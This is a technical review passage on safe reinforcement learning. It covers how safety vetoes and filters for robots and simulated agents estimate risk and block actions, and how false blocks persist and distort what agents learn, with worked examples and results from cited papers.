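Disagreement within an ensemble works better when the agent reaches states that the estimator seldom saw in training. In *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed*, Pecqueux-Guézénec, Doncieux and Perrin-Gilbert (2025) trained a safety policy in simulation and then used it to protect a second policy as it learned to reach goals. An ensemble of five critics estimated how many steps the safety policy would need to return to a safe region. The safety policy took over when the average of the worst 10% of these estimates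 was too high, or when another set of critics predicted that the system would come too close to failure.

They added the second condition because the number of steps back to safety is finite for a recoverable state and infinite for an unrecoverable one. A neural network is a continuous function and tends to smooth over that jump, so it can give a low estimate for an unrecoverable state that is close to a recoverable one.

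In twelve training runs on a cart balancing a pole, the worst run had 27 failures in 500,000 steps, and some runs had none. The researchers found that the safety policy was already in control at every failure. The system had detected the danger but switched to that policy too late.

In a typical case, the critics' estimates differed widely well before the failure. The spread rose and fell as control passed between the two policies, because the goal-seeking policy took the cart to places that the safety policy had rarely visited in training. The veto used only the average of the estimates, so the warning in their spread had no effect on it.

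This is promising, but one traced episode does not show how often the critics disagree just as strongly when nothing goes wrong. The number of failures also varied greatly with the pretrained safety policy, from none in three runs with one policy to more than 25 in the worst run with another.

### Using the error the robot can observe

A robot can also check its last prediction against what happened. The filter in *When World Models Lie* does this at every step:

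1. It encodes the new observation and measures the distance between this latent and the one the world model predicted.
2. It sets a radius from the errors so far, aiming to cover 80% of them in the long run. The radius grows after an error it failed to cover and can shrink otherwise.
3. It predicts the next latent for the agent's proposed action and searches within the radius for the latent with the lowest safety value.
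4. It hands control to the fallback if that lowest value is at or below the threshold.

In the cart example, if the model predicts a position 0.9 metres from the edge and recent predictions have been off by up to 0.3 metres, the filter judges the action as if the cart might end up 0.6 metres from the edge. A cap, set on held-out trajectories, stops the radius from growing so large that it includes latents that correspond to no physical state. At the start, when few prediction errors have been recorded, the filter sets the radius to the cap.

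On the slippery floor, the prediction error rose as soon as the car entered the zone, and the filter steered the car away in time. But the method becomes more cautious only after at least one bad prediction, so it cannot prevent a failure caused by the first one.

The hardware test used an arm that tipped a tomato from a dustpan into a bin, and a tomato outside the bin counted as a failure. The researchers replayed 20 successful and 20 failed recordings in each of three conditions with each of four filters, making 480 runs:

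- Under ordinary conditions, all four filters rescued many of the recordings that had originally failed.
- When the arm suddenly jerked the tomato out of the pan, LatentSafe and ACoFi prevented few failures. UNISafe and the new filter prevented many, since the jerk was an unfamiliar action and also produced large prediction errors.
- When the world model received camera images ten steps late, or about two-thirds of a second, the best of the other filters rescued only half as many recordings as the new one. In one such run, UNISafe's disagreement score stayed below its threshold throughout.

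These results fit the simulations. Disagreement detected the new action but missed a fault that left each input looking normal. The recorded actions were fixed, so the runs could not test how an agent would respond to being overruled. The search raised the computing time per step from about 17 to 40 milliseconds, still within the 67 available at 15 steps a second.

The accompanying theorem gives only loose protection. At the hardware settings, it guarantees that in at least 75% of trajectories, the error exceeds the radius on at most 45% of steps, plus a term that shrinks as the trajectory gets longer. For 100 steps, this term is 17 percentage points, which raises the limit to 62% of steps. The theorem also assumes that new trajectories are comparable to the calibration ones, which may not hold once the filter intervenes.

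### Training against the worst plausible outcome

Another approach adds the pessimism during training. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (Seo and Bajcsy, 2026) considers a robot arm sliding a fried egg from a spatula onto a plate. The same motion may serve the egg or flip it over, depending on how oily the spatula is, which the cameras can't measure. A filter that averages over these outcomes can be too optimistic.

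LUCID trains the safety policy alongside an opponent, a network that shifts the world model's prediction towards the outcome with the lowest safety value. Training penalizes the opponent if the shifted prediction strays too far from the original, or if the resulting latent looks unlike the training data. The safety policy and critic learn from these shifted predictions. LUCID therefore uses unfamiliarity to keep the opponent from producing unfamiliar transitions, whereas UNISafe uses it to keep the robot away from them.

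How far the opponent may shift the prediction is crucial. For a simulated car that could drift sideways by surprise, Seo and Bajcsy compared each filter with the exact answer:

| Limits on the opponent | Unsafe states accepted | Safe states rejected |
|---|---|---|
| No opponent | 33.7% | 0.0% |
| Half the calibrated distance | 27.1% | 0.1% |
| Calibrated distance | 6.6% | 2.3% |
| Twice the calibrated distance | 0.7% | 73.3% |
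| Calibrated distance, unfamiliar latents allowed | 0.0% | 75.9% |

In a simulated pouring task with blocks of varying weight and friction, LUCID reduced one policy's failure rate from 54% to 19% and raised its success rate from 44% to 73%. When the opponent was not restricted to familiar latents, the policy never succeeded with the resulting filter. In physical-arm tests with the fried egg, LUCID reduced the failure rate from 44% to 13%.

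The arm encountered three spatula surfaces with different friction, but the opponent can only exaggerate outcomes that the world model has learned, as Seo and Bajcsy acknowledge. LUCID is therefore better suited to hidden variation within the training data than to entirely new dynamics.

### The cost of blocking everything unfamiliar

The simplest policy is to veto every unfamiliar case, but the fewer of those cases are dangerous, the more safe proposals it blocks. Suppose 100 of the cart's 1,000 proposals are unfamiliar, and 5 of those are dangerous. If the veto would otherwise have allowed all 100, blocking them stops 5 dangerous proposals and adds 95 false blocks. The cart makes 980 safe proposals in total, so the false-block rate α rises by almost 10 percentage points.

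Repeated vetoes within an episode can also keep an agent from finishing its task. In *When World Models Lie*, a simulated arm had to place a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase, and the researchers disturbed the world model by changing its time step or delaying its images. UNISafe had the fewest failures but often left the task unfinished. Its disagreement score repeatedly crossed the threshold and triggered the fallback, and the arm eventually stalled in states from which it could not recover. The new filter, which does not forbid unfamiliar states, let the arm back away from the vase and then returned control to the agent. It had the highest success rate of the filters tested, although it also left more episodes unfinished than under normal conditions.

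A generally cautious safety policy can also keep an agent from reaching its goals. On the cart-pole task, the goal-seeking policy trained by Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues reached about 70% of its goals, compared with 98% for an agent trained without protection, partly because the safety policy kept the cart away from goals near the ends of the track. A stricter threshold eliminated failures in every run but made far fewer goals reachable. On a simulated drone, protection had almost no effect on the share of goals reached.

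An unfinished task is usually better than a toppled vase, since the arm can try again. But the drone and the balancing cart cannot safely stop acting, so if their veto rejects every unfamiliar action, they need a fallback that works in unfamiliar states.

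## Blocked actions that are never tried again

A veto that stops an unfamiliar action also prevents the trial that would have made it familiar. If the action was safe, the estimator may never receive the evidence that would lower its score. This argument has three premises:

- The estimator learns outcomes only from actions that run.
- The veto stops every action that scores above ε.
- Nothing else informs the estimator about the actions it blocks.

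If all three hold, a false block (one on an action whose true risk is below ε) is permanent, because the score stays above ε. If a score is wrongly below ε, the action runs, and the estimator corrects the miss only after the action's failures enter the data and push the score up.

The outcome of the fallback doesn't show what the blocked action would have done. When the cart proposes a dash and makes an emergency stop instead, the safe result comes from the stop. A system that recorded it under the dash would train its critic to rate dashing as safe.

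### Ten trials per action

Suppose the cart tries each action ten times and uses the share of failures as its score. With ε = 0.10, the veto blocks an action that failed two or more times. An action with a true risk of 0.05 should pass, but it fails at least twice with probability

1 − 0.95¹⁰ − 10 × 0.05 × 0.95⁹ ≈ 8.6%

Its score is then at least 0.20, and no further trial can lower it. An action with a true risk of 0.20 should not pass, but it fails at most once with probability

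0.80¹⁰ + 10 × 0.20 × 0.80⁹ ≈ 38%

Misses are more common at first, but the cart keeps using the actions it allows. If it updates the score after every trial, on average the riskier action's score crosses the threshold after about nine more trials, 1.7 of which fail.

Updating also makes the veto more likely to block the safer action. A run of bad luck at any later point can push the action's score above 0.10, and one crossing ends its trials for good. The veto eventually blocks about 32% of actions with a true risk of 0.05, nearly four times the share it blocks after the first ten trials. Under the three premises, the set of permitted actions can only shrink.

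Waiting longer before the first verdict makes wrongful blocks less likely but allows more failures. With fifty trials, the first verdict wrongly blocks the safer action only 3.8% of the time. However, an action with a true risk of 0.20 fails ten times on average during those trials instead of twice.

A neural network doesn't keep a separate record for each action, so training on permitted actions also changes the scores of blocked ones. This may correct a false block, either by luck or because the actions really are similar. But the blocked action is never tried, so it produces no outcome that could correct its score.

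### The hot stove effect

Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, described this asymmetry in people and organisations. They called it the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and then avoided cold ones too. Learners who repeat what has worked become biased against alternatives that at first look worse than they are, especially risky or new ones. Slower or less precise learning reduces this bias but also makes learners more likely to stay with poor alternatives.

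In *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (work first presented in 2020), Denrell (2024) proves that the bias remains even if a bad first impression reduces the number of later trials without ending them. In his example, a learner draws two payoffs from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then draws ten more if their average is positive but only one more if it is negative. The average of all the draws has an expected value of −0.141 and is negative 58.7% of the time. This happens because the first two draws make up two-thirds of the weight in the final average when their own average is negative, but only a sixth when it is positive.

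For a risk estimator, the bias has the opposite sign, since trying dangerous-looking actions less often leaves their risk overstated on average. A veto that blocks such actions only some of the time therefore still produces a bias, though it fades as trials accumulate. Correct Bayesian updating doesn't fully remove the problem either. Denrell shows that Bayesian learners are right on average, but that most of them end up underestimating the payoff when payoffs and prior beliefs are both normally distributed.

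This bias affects the actions that the veto blocks. It can occur alongside the underestimation of risk in the actions that run, which comes from choosing the lowest of several noisy scores.

### One-sided feedback

Computer scientists call a related problem apple tasting, because the learner finds out whether an apple is good only by biting into it. Bechavod and Roth (2022), in *Individually Fair Learning with One-Sided Feedback*, distinguish this from ordinary trial and error, where the learner always sees the result of its choice. In apple tasting, the learner finds out whether accepting or rejecting a case was right only if it accepts the case. Wrong rejections still count against the learner, even though it doesn't observe them.

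An example shows how much the missing feedback matters. Suppose the cart receives 10,000 proposals, 100 each of 100 kinds, and either every kind is dangerous or exactly one is safe. If the cart could see what blocked proposals would have done, it could make at most one mistake by blocking everything until a blocked proposal turned out to be safe, and then allowing that kind.

The cart observes outcomes only for the proposals it executes, so it must try each kind to learn about it. If all kinds are dangerous, trying each one once causes 100 failures. If the cart never tries one kind and that kind is the safe one, it makes 100 false blocks. Either way, the number of mistakes can reach the square root of the number of proposals.

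*Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami, 2026) proves that square-root growth is the best possible rate for problems of this type, apart from logarithmic factors, even if the learner chooses the order in which it judges the cases. The paper counts a failure and a false block as equal mistakes. If a fall is far worse than a lost dash, the cart should leave more kinds untried and accept more false blocks.

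### Selective labels

Researchers who study lending, bail and hiring call this gap selective labels. A bank, for example, sees repayment only on the loans it grants. Wei (2020), in *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem*, asks when a decision-maker should stop accepting cases that share one unknown success rate. Each acceptance brings a gain or a loss, along with information about that rate. A rejection brings no gain, loss or information, so the decision-maker's estimate stays the same. If rejecting was the best choice once, it therefore remains the best choice.

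If later rewards count for less than earlier ones, the best policy is a threshold that starts lenient and tightens as evidence accumulates. This policy can permanently stop accepting, sometimes wrongly. If all rewards count equally over an unlimited future, the best policy always accepts with some positive probability. A permanent false block may therefore be reasonable for a cart with a short service life, but is harder to justify for a veto that will run indefinitely.

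*Learning the Truth From Only One Side of the Story* (Jiang, Jiang and Pacchiano, 2020) proves that ordinary retraining can fail permanently. In its example, one kind of case makes up a tenth of the data and shares no features with the rest. If the true value of that kind of case is just on the accepting side of the cutoff, the first fitted model rejects it with a probability that does not shrink towards zero. The learner then gets no more examples of it, and the total loss grows in proportion to time.

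### Why the log looks accurate

The records of a running veto conceal this problem. Take again 1,000 proposals, 20 of them dangerous, and a veto that misses 5% of the dangerous ones. The only outcomes in the log come from proposals that ran:

| False-block rate α | Safe proposals run | Dangerous proposals run | Correct among executed | Blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 882 | 1 | 99.9% | 117 |
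| 50% | 490 | 1 | 99.8% | 509 |

The second veto stops five times as many safe proposals, yet its accuracy on executed actions is almost the same. Its higher block count could also come from a reckless agent. The miss rate β can't be estimated from the log either, because the log shows one failure but not how many dangerous proposals the veto stopped.

Retraining on the log leaves the next estimator with the same gap. In *Fair Classification with Partial Feedback*, Keswani, Mehrotra and Celis (2024) reweight past cases to correct for the kinds that earlier decisions over-represented. They do this only where they have observed enough outcomes, because reweighting cannot correct for a region with no records.

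### False blocks in safety critics

In theory, SQRL's critic predicts the future of an agent whose actions are filtered by the veto, so its training target should use a next action that passes the veto. But Srinivasan and colleagues report that early in training the critic predicted that most actions would fail, and so it would "falsely reject most safe actions" that could have raised the reward. So in practice they drew the next action in the target from the agent without the veto.

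This keeps an untrained veto out of the training target, but the critic then estimates the agent's risk without a veto. When the cart proposes an action two metres from the edge, that difference is enough to make the veto block an action it should allow. The difference shrinks if the agent learns to avoid actions the critic scores as risky, as SQRL's later training encourages.

On a simulated four-legged robot, training the critic on fresh episodes also significantly increased reward in the later task. Srinivasan and colleagues attribute this to a less pessimistic critic.

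When no action passes, SQRL runs the one with the lowest risk score, so it collects some outcomes even if its critic rejects everything. But the researchers observed that these actions typically steadied the robot and limited its reward for the rest of the episode. Their outcomes provide little evidence about the bolder actions that the critic may have blocked wrongly.

*Enhance Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Representation Learning* (Doan, Le and Ta, 2025) shows how false blocks can stop an agent from learning a task at all. The agent can turn left, turn right or move forward on a small grid with lava in some cells, and it receives a reward only at the far corner. One veto the paper tests, taken from earlier work, uses scores learned on related grids and treats an action as unsafe if its score is worse than the average for that state. Unless all the scores are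 equal, at least one action is worse than average, so the veto blocks an action even where no lava is near.

The agent with the permanent veto stayed close to the start and earned no reward, while an agent without a veto reached the goal. Doan and colleagues then trained an encoder to place safe and unsafe states far apart, and applied the veto only when the current state resembled stored unsafe ones. With this change, the agent explored the whole grid and solved the task. It entered the lava more often than the agent with the permanent veto, but much less often than the one without a veto.

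The experiment used three grids and three training runs per method. The veto's scores came from earlier training and did not change as the agent learned, so the blocks persisted by design. The results show how lasting false blocks affect exploration, but they do not measure how often an estimator that keeps learning would retain them.

Deliberate pessimism, such as the overestimates that Bharadhwaj and colleagues train into their critic, is likely to add false blocks of this kind.

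### Learning where failure is tolerable

One reply is that the estimator can learn from outcomes collected before the veto matters, as SQRL's critic does during pre-training. For example, a robot that will later run at 0.4 metres per second first learns at 0.3.

This approach requires a period of failures, and the agent then depends on whatever that period covered. On a task in which a robot hand rotates a cube, Srinivasan and colleagues found that the resulting policy was overly cautious: it dropped the cube less often than an agent without a safety critic, but performed the task less well. The later task required larger rotations than the first. A critic that kept blocking safe movements would produce this pattern, but the result doesn't show whether any of the blocked movements were safe.

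Collecting all the data first is also inefficient. Jiang and colleagues compare a learner that accepts everything for an initial period and then stops updating with one that keeps learning. They guarantee an average loss of x after on the order of 1/x³ rounds for the first learner and 1/x² for the second. At x = 0.01, ignoring constants and logarithms, the first needs a million rounds and the second ten thousand.

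Failures in a simulator do almost no harm. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) describes finding the largest set of safe states and actions as a solved problem when training in simulation, but a far more difficult one in the real world. If a simulated floor is more slippery than the real one, for example, the estimator learns to block actions that are actually safe, and more practice in the simulator won't correct the error.

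Learning the simulator from real data brings back the original problem. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a safety filter on imagined runs of a learned model. Each run ends when the model's uncertainty gets too high, either at one step or in total over the run, and training penalises the filter for leaving the region where uncertainty is low. This prevents the filter from learning from unreliable predictions. But the model's uncertainty is high where the agent has little real experience, which includes the actions that the veto has always blocked.

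### Making exceptions to the veto

A designer can also let some blocked actions run. Helmbold and colleagues, who introduced apple tasting in 2000, proposed turning some rejections into acceptances at random, with a probability that falls over time. Any kind of blocked action can then run and be shown to be safe, but dangerous actions can run too.

With α = 10%, the veto blocks 117 of 1,000 proposals, and 19 of those blocks are correct. If the cart runs a random 5% of the blocked proposals, it executes about six, one of them dangerous. The veto already misses one dangerous proposal, so these exceptions roughly double the number of dangerous actions executed.

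Correction is also slow. An action with two failures in ten trials needs at least ten more trials without a failure before its score falls back to 0.10. If one in twenty blocked proposals is allowed through as an exception, those ten trials take about 200 proposals of that action. If the action's true risk is 0.05, the chance that all ten trials pass without a failure is about 60%.

Random exceptions work even less well when the agent needs several blocked actions in a row. In the experiments of Doan and colleagues, the veto was inactive on a random 5% of checks, yet the agent still failed to reach the goal. At that rate, five consecutive actions that the veto would block all get through about once in three million attempts. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 survey of research problems, notes that an agent exploring at random can also destroy itself or enter a state it cannot leave.

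Trials near the threshold are a more selective exception. SQRL's pre-training targets actions that score just below ε, because their outcomes help most in placing the boundary between safe and unsafe actions. These actions are already allowed, so trying them helps correct false blocks only if the network generalizes from, say, an allowed action that scores 0.09 to a similar blocked one that scores 0.11. The trials may do nothing to correct the score of a safe action at 0.60.

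Jiang and colleagues make exceptions where the model is uncertain. In terms of risk, their rule subtracts an allowance for uncertainty from the score, whereas Wu and colleagues add a margin for caution. Suppose an action has an estimated risk of 0.12 and an uncertainty of 0.04. Adding the margin gives a score of 0.16, so the action stays blocked and no new data arrive to reduce the uncertainty. Subtracting the allowance gives 0.08, so the action runs and produces data that can reduce it.

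Jiang and colleagues report that their method had lower losses than several common methods on standard datasets. But their loss for each wrong decision is proportional to the distance from the cutoff, which suits loan decisions better than physical dangers such as falling down the stairs. They also cite a study of spam filtering in which simple retraining worked better than making random exceptions, so the theoretical risk of a permanent error doesn't always determine which method works best.

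Keswani and colleagues limit the harm directly by capping the share of accepted cases that turn out badly. Suppose the cart's cap is 1%, and five of its 1,000 actions in familiar conditions have failed. It can then try five experimental actions and stay under the cap even if all five fail. On two datasets about income and credit, their method collected better data with only a small loss in predictive performance. Such a cap makes sense when each failure is one bad loan among many, but not when a single failure would destroy the cart.

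### Extending permission step by step

If risk changes smoothly, the outcomes of permitted actions can also justify unblocking similar actions. SafeOpt, an algorithm that Sui and colleagues published in 2015, starts with a few settings known to be safe. It then repeatedly adds settings that must also be safe, given a limit on how fast the safety measure can change (*Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization*, 2024). This limit is the Lipschitz constant, L.

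For the cart, let the safety measure be the distance left to the edge after an emergency stop, which must be at least 0.2 metres. Unknown to the cart, this distance is 0.7 − 0.5v metres at a speed of v metres per second. The cart knows that 0.4 m/s is safe and assumes that each extra 1 m/s costs at most 1 metre, so L = 1. Ignoring measurement error, it proceeds as follows:

| Speed tried (m/s) | Distance measured (m) | Highest speed now permitted (m/s) |
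|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| 0.7 | 0.35 | 0.85 |
| 0.85 | 0.275 | 0.925 |

The permitted speed approaches the true limit of 1.0 m/s, and the cart never makes an unsafe trial. But the method depends on L. If the designer sets L to 0.3, below the true rate of 0.5, the first measurement permits 1.4 m/s, a speed at which the cart stops with no distance left. If L is 10, the first measurement permits only 0.43 m/s, and most false blocks last much longer.

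The method also needs a safety measure that varies among safe outcomes. A critic that records only whether the cart fell would score the three stops in the table the same, so it could not detect the shrinking margin.

Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, extend the approach to agents that move through a series of states. Their algorithm, SafeMDP, lets the agent enter a new state only if the state is safe according to the estimates, can be reached from the known safe set, and has a safe route back to that set. The agent then goes to the most uncertain state whose measurement could enlarge the set.

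Under the theorem's assumptions, the agent avoids every unsafe state with a chosen probability and explores the whole region it can safely reach, to within a set accuracy. The theorem assumes the agent knows how its actions move it between states, that its starting set is safe, and that the safety measure is smooth to a known degree. Turchetta and colleagues note that the task is impossible without such regularity, for example if safety can change abruptly from one state to the next.

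In a test of SafeMDP, a simulated rover had to avoid steep slopes on a map of Martian terrain measuring 120 by 70 metres. The rover explored over 80% of the area it could safely reach and attempted no unsafe move. A version without the return condition soon got stuck, and one without the safety condition tried to cross the rim of a crater.

The rover test used a margin of 1.4 standard deviations, far smaller than the theorem requires. At a permitted failure probability of 0.05, the theorem's formula gives a margin of about 360 standard deviations after 100 measurements, even if its factor for terrain complexity is only 1. Turchetta and colleagues chose the smaller margin to avoid excessive caution, so the result supports the method in practice but doesn't test its guarantee. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) points out that some popular versions of SafeOpt also omit the Lipschitz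 bound when they compute the safe set.

Some false blocks remain even if every assumption holds. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) explains that the best result such a method can reach depends on where it starts. If two safe ranges of speed have a dangerous range between them, a cart that starts in one is never allowed to try the other.

The Uncertain Safety Critic of Bethell and colleagues also uses neighbouring examples to adjust uncertain scores. It does not require the Lipschitz constant to be known, but it offers no comparable guarantee that a newly permitted action is safe.

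### Asking people about blocked actions

A person can judge a blocked action without anyone running it. These judgments give the estimator labels for actions that the veto would otherwise leave without data, and reviewing a random sample of blocks is enough to estimate how many were mistaken.

Reviewing every block would take a lot of reviewer time. The cart makes one proposal a second, so 117 blocks per 1,000 proposals means about seven reviews a minute. The reviewer can also only predict the outcome of a blocked action, not observe it. Wei describes a proposal to fill in missing labels only where human experts are highly confident. This limits errors but leaves the borderline cases unlabeled, where the veto's decision is most likely to be wrong. Bakshi and Bose found a similar gap when the person comparing robot movements could not choose between nearly equal ones.

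Using several reviewers can reduce the effect of one person's bias. Bechavod and Roth use panels whose members may disagree. However, their panels judge whether decisions are fair, and the true outcomes are still known only for accepted cases. Adding reviewers doesn't help if they all lack the same information. If they work from camera images that don't show whether the landing is wet, they can't tell which of the cart's blocked proposals were safe.

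## How blocking changes what the agent learns and proposes

A veto affects both the estimator and the agent. An agent trained with a veto in place receives the reward and next state that the executed action produced, even if it proposed a different action. It therefore learns a different task, in which the veto's decisions, including its errors, are part of how the environment responds. After training, a block can still change what the agent proposes next.

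For example, when the cart is one metre from the edge and must keep 0.4 metres of clearance, its projection filter cuts any speed above 0.6 m/s to 0.6, so proposals of 0.7, 1.0 and 1.5 m/s all have the same result.

### The veto in the environment or in the policy

*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of training an agent with such a filter. Both use an actor, which proposes actions, and a task critic, which predicts future reward instead of failure.

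If the filter is part of the environment, the task critic learns the value of proposals and the training algorithm doesn't change. If the filter is instead the policy's last layer, the task critic learns only the value of executed actions, and training must also calculate how a small change in the proposal affects the executed action.

Many algorithms improve the actor by following the slope of the task critic. With u for the proposal and a for the executed action, that slope is

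- dQ(s,u)/du with the filter in the environment
- dQ(s,a)/da × da/du with the filter in the policy

The filter, which turns the actor's proposal into the executed action, can be treated as part of the policy or as part of the environment. The two designs are otherwise the same, and Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable return is the same in both. For algorithms such as A2C, which sample actions at random and learn only the value of states, the training updates are also identical. The choice matters for algorithms with a deterministic actor, such as TD3.

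### Action aliasing

Action aliasing occurs when a filter maps many proposals to one executed action, as the cart's filter does by reducing every speed above 0.6 m/s to 0.6. Suppose the best speed at this spot is 0.3 m/s, but the untrained actor proposes 1.0. With the filter in the environment, proposals of 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 m/s all earn the same reward as 0.6, so an accurate task critic has zero slope there. With the filter in the policy, the task critic's slope at 0.6 favours slower speeds, but da/du is zero because small changes around 1.0 leave the executed speed at 0.6. In both cases, the actor receives no signal to slow down.

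When an action has several components, the filter may remove the learning signal for only some of them. If the filter corrects the cart's forward speed, the actor can still learn about sideways speed, but both signals can disappear if limits on both speeds apply at once.

When the filter is part of the policy, its geometry makes the gradient zero, and this affects every update. If the filter is instead part of the environment, the gradient is zero only when the task critic is accurate. A neural network critic tends to smooth over flat regions, and the remaining slope may happen to point in the right direction. Markgraf and colleagues therefore expected aliasing to do more harm when the filter is in the policy.

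Their tests with TD3 largely agreed. They trained agents to balance a pendulum, stabilise a quadrotor, manage a building's energy use and steer around obstacles, with seven runs per method. The environment design did clearly better on every task except the pendulum, where the policy design did slightly better. Several runs with the filter in the policy failed to converge.

### Four runs that never learned

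Aliasing can also stop an agent from learning at all when the filter is part of the environment. Kushwaha and Biron trained ten agents this way on two tasks in which a cart balances a pole. Four never learned, with returns between 8 and 32, while the others reached about 136.

In a stalled run, the filter mapped 55% of the action range to a single action. The task critic's value varied by less than 0.001 across the whole range, compared with 1.14 in a healthy run. This aliasing explains why the critic was flat over the 55%, but it was just as flat over the rest. Kushwaha and Biron attribute this to much of the range collapsing early in training, which leads the critic to learn a value that does not depend on the action. The actor then has no gradient to follow anywhere in the range.

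Their remedy subtracts a penalty from the reward used to train the task critic:

penalty = w × ((proposal − executed action) / half the action range)²

Suppose the cart's speed can range from 0 to 2 m/s, so that half the range is 1, and w = 0.3. The penalty is then 0.243 for a proposal of 1.5 m/s, 0.048 for 1.0 m/s and 0.003 for 0.7 m/s. The cart still moves at 0.6 m/s in all three cases, but the task critic's estimate now rises as the proposal gets closer to 0.6 m/s. Once the actor proposes speeds that the filter doesn't change, ordinary reward can guide its proposals down to 0.3 m/s.

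With w = 0.3, all four stalled runs recovered to returns of 134–137 without violations, and the healthy runs were unaffected. With w = 1, one run recovered only partly.

In principle, the penalty doesn't lower the best achievable return, because the agent can avoid it by proposing the corrected action. But an agent that varies its actions at random is penalized often if it operates right at the limit, so it has a reason to stay further from it. In tests by Markgraf and colleagues, large penalty weights made pendulum performance much worse for some agents with the filter in the environment.

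The penalty also passes the estimator's errors on to the agent. It discourages safe actions that the veto wrongly blocks as much as dangerous actions that it rightly blocks, and it doesn't apply to dangerous actions that the veto misses. An agent trained this way may keep avoiding the wrongly blocked actions even after engineers install a better estimator.

### Which action the task critic should learn from

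A common alternative trains the task critic on executed actions but still has the actor maximise the critic's value for its own proposals. Whenever the filter intervenes, the actor relies on the critic's value for a proposal that the critic was not trained on. Kushwaha and Biron found that, even with the penalty, one of ten runs using this method on the pole tasks stalled. That run's return was 31, and 92% of its episodes broke a limit that the filter was supposed to enforce. Recovery RL avoids this mismatch by storing the agent's own proposal when it trains the task policy.

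When the filter is part of the policy, penalizing the reward can't restore the learning signal, because the derivative of the executed action with respect to the proposed one, da/du, remains zero. One remedy adds the squared size of the filter's correction directly to the actor's training loss, but this moves proposals only to the boundary of the permitted set. Markgraf and colleagues instead train another critic to predict the total of future corrections, which can move proposals into the interior.

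The extra critic did better on the balancing and energy tasks, where safe operation and good performance mostly go together. The simpler loss did better among obstacles, where the best safe action usually lies on the boundary. On every task, at least one of these remedies matched or beat the penalised environment design, but training took 3 to 12 times as much computing time.

An agent can also learn to depend on the filter. When Kushwaha and Biron switched it off after training, their penalised quadrotor agents still averaged at most 2.1% unsafe episodes in any task, but on the two pole tasks, unsafe episodes rose from almost none to 29.5% and 15.3%.

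### When a filter costs no reward

Training behind a veto need not reduce the return an agent can eventually reach. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, prove this for a filter that is both fully safe and as permissive as possible. They start from the largest set of states in which some policy can avoid failure forever with certainty. An action is safe if it is sure to keep the system in this set. A perfect filter then meets two conditions:

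- It always executes a safe action.
- It never changes an action that is already safe.

As the agent's proposals range over all actions, the executed actions range over exactly the safe ones. Writing φ(s,a) for the action that the filter executes,

max over all a of { r(s,φ(s,a)) + γ E[V(s')] } = max over safe a of { r(s,a) + γ E[V(s')] }

where r is the reward and V(s') is the value of the next state. The left side is the agent's problem behind the filter, and the right side is the problem of finding the best policy that never fails. Since the two equations are the same, so are their solutions. An agent that is nearly optimal behind the filter is therefore, with the same filter in place, nearly as good as the best safe policy.

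The theorem is consistent with the stalled runs because it concerns the best policy that exists. An algorithm reaches that policy only if its own requirements, including enough exploration, still hold with the filter in place. Aliasing can keep a neural network from finding a policy that the theorem shows exists.

### Estimator errors that break the result

A false block violates the condition that safe actions pass unchanged. If the best safe policy needs the blocked action, training with the veto in place cannot recover the lost return. A miss can let an unsafe action through, and the agent may then earn more than any safe policy could. If a risky shortcut saves time and its risk score of 0.09 is low enough to pass the veto, training can reward the agent for using it, unless failures lose more reward than the shortcut gains.

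A filter that cannot tell wet landings from dry ones cannot meet both conditions at once.

The theorem also assumes that the filter and the environment stay fixed. A safety critic that keeps learning violates this assumption, because the agent's task changes as the critic does. The theorem defines safety as a failure probability of exactly zero. On the cart's polished floor, even the best policy fails one time in a hundred when it starts two metres from the edge, so that state is outside the safe set. A veto with ε = 0.10 accepts such risks, so the theorem does not cover it.

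Oh and colleagues tested two approximate filters on a simulated car. The car had to reach a goal among pillars in one task and circle quickly inside a square of walls in the other. Both filters used the same learned fallback. One compared a learned safety value with a threshold. The other simulated the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback, and allowed the action only if the car stopped safely.

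The simulating filter had no violations in five training runs per task. The learned value allowed some because of approximation errors, but fewer than either unfiltered method. Both filtered agents matched or exceeded the unfiltered agents' returns. On the circling task, the simulating filter gave a clearly higher return than the learned value. These results support the view that a good filter can block actions with little loss of return, but the filter without violations relied on a simulator at every step.

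### Back and forth at the edge of the recovery zone

An earlier experiment, reported in *Learning to Recover for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023), shows how a veto can keep an agent from finishing its task. Wang, Yuan and Ren trained a safety critic on random movements, then trained a recovery policy to lower the critic's scores. They kept both fixed while training a simulated robot to reach targets among obstacles. The recovery policy took over whenever the critic's score was too high.

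When an obstacle stood between the robot and its target, the task policy could drive the robot towards the target and into the zone where the recovery policy took control. The recovery policy then drove it out, and the task policy drove it back in. The robot sometimes stayed stuck in this loop even after training had converged. When the robot was between the obstacle and the target, both policies pushed it in the same direction and learning sped up.

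To reduce the conflict, the researchers added a reward for proposing actions similar to the recovery policy's:

extra reward = c × f(risk) × (proposed action · recovery action)

Here c sets the strength, and f rises from near 0 at low risk to 1 at high risk. The dot product is positive when the two actions point in similar directions and negative when they point in opposite directions. The agent can therefore learn to turn away from the zone on its own.

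Wang, Yuan and Ren then switched the veto off and averaged ten runs of each trained policy:

| Training | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| No veto | 22.1 | 15.8 |
| Veto | 23.7 | 8.0 |
| Veto and extra reward, smooth version of f | 22.2 | 4.3 |
| Veto and extra reward, version of f that reaches 1 at the threshold | 22.6 | 5.8 |

Training with the veto on halved the policy's safety cost when it ran without the veto. Adding the extra reward term lowered that cost further but slightly reduced the task reward. These averages don't show how often the robot got stuck with the veto on. The extra reward also depends on the critic, so a false block would teach the agent to retreat from a safe place.

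### Two agents that look the same until a block

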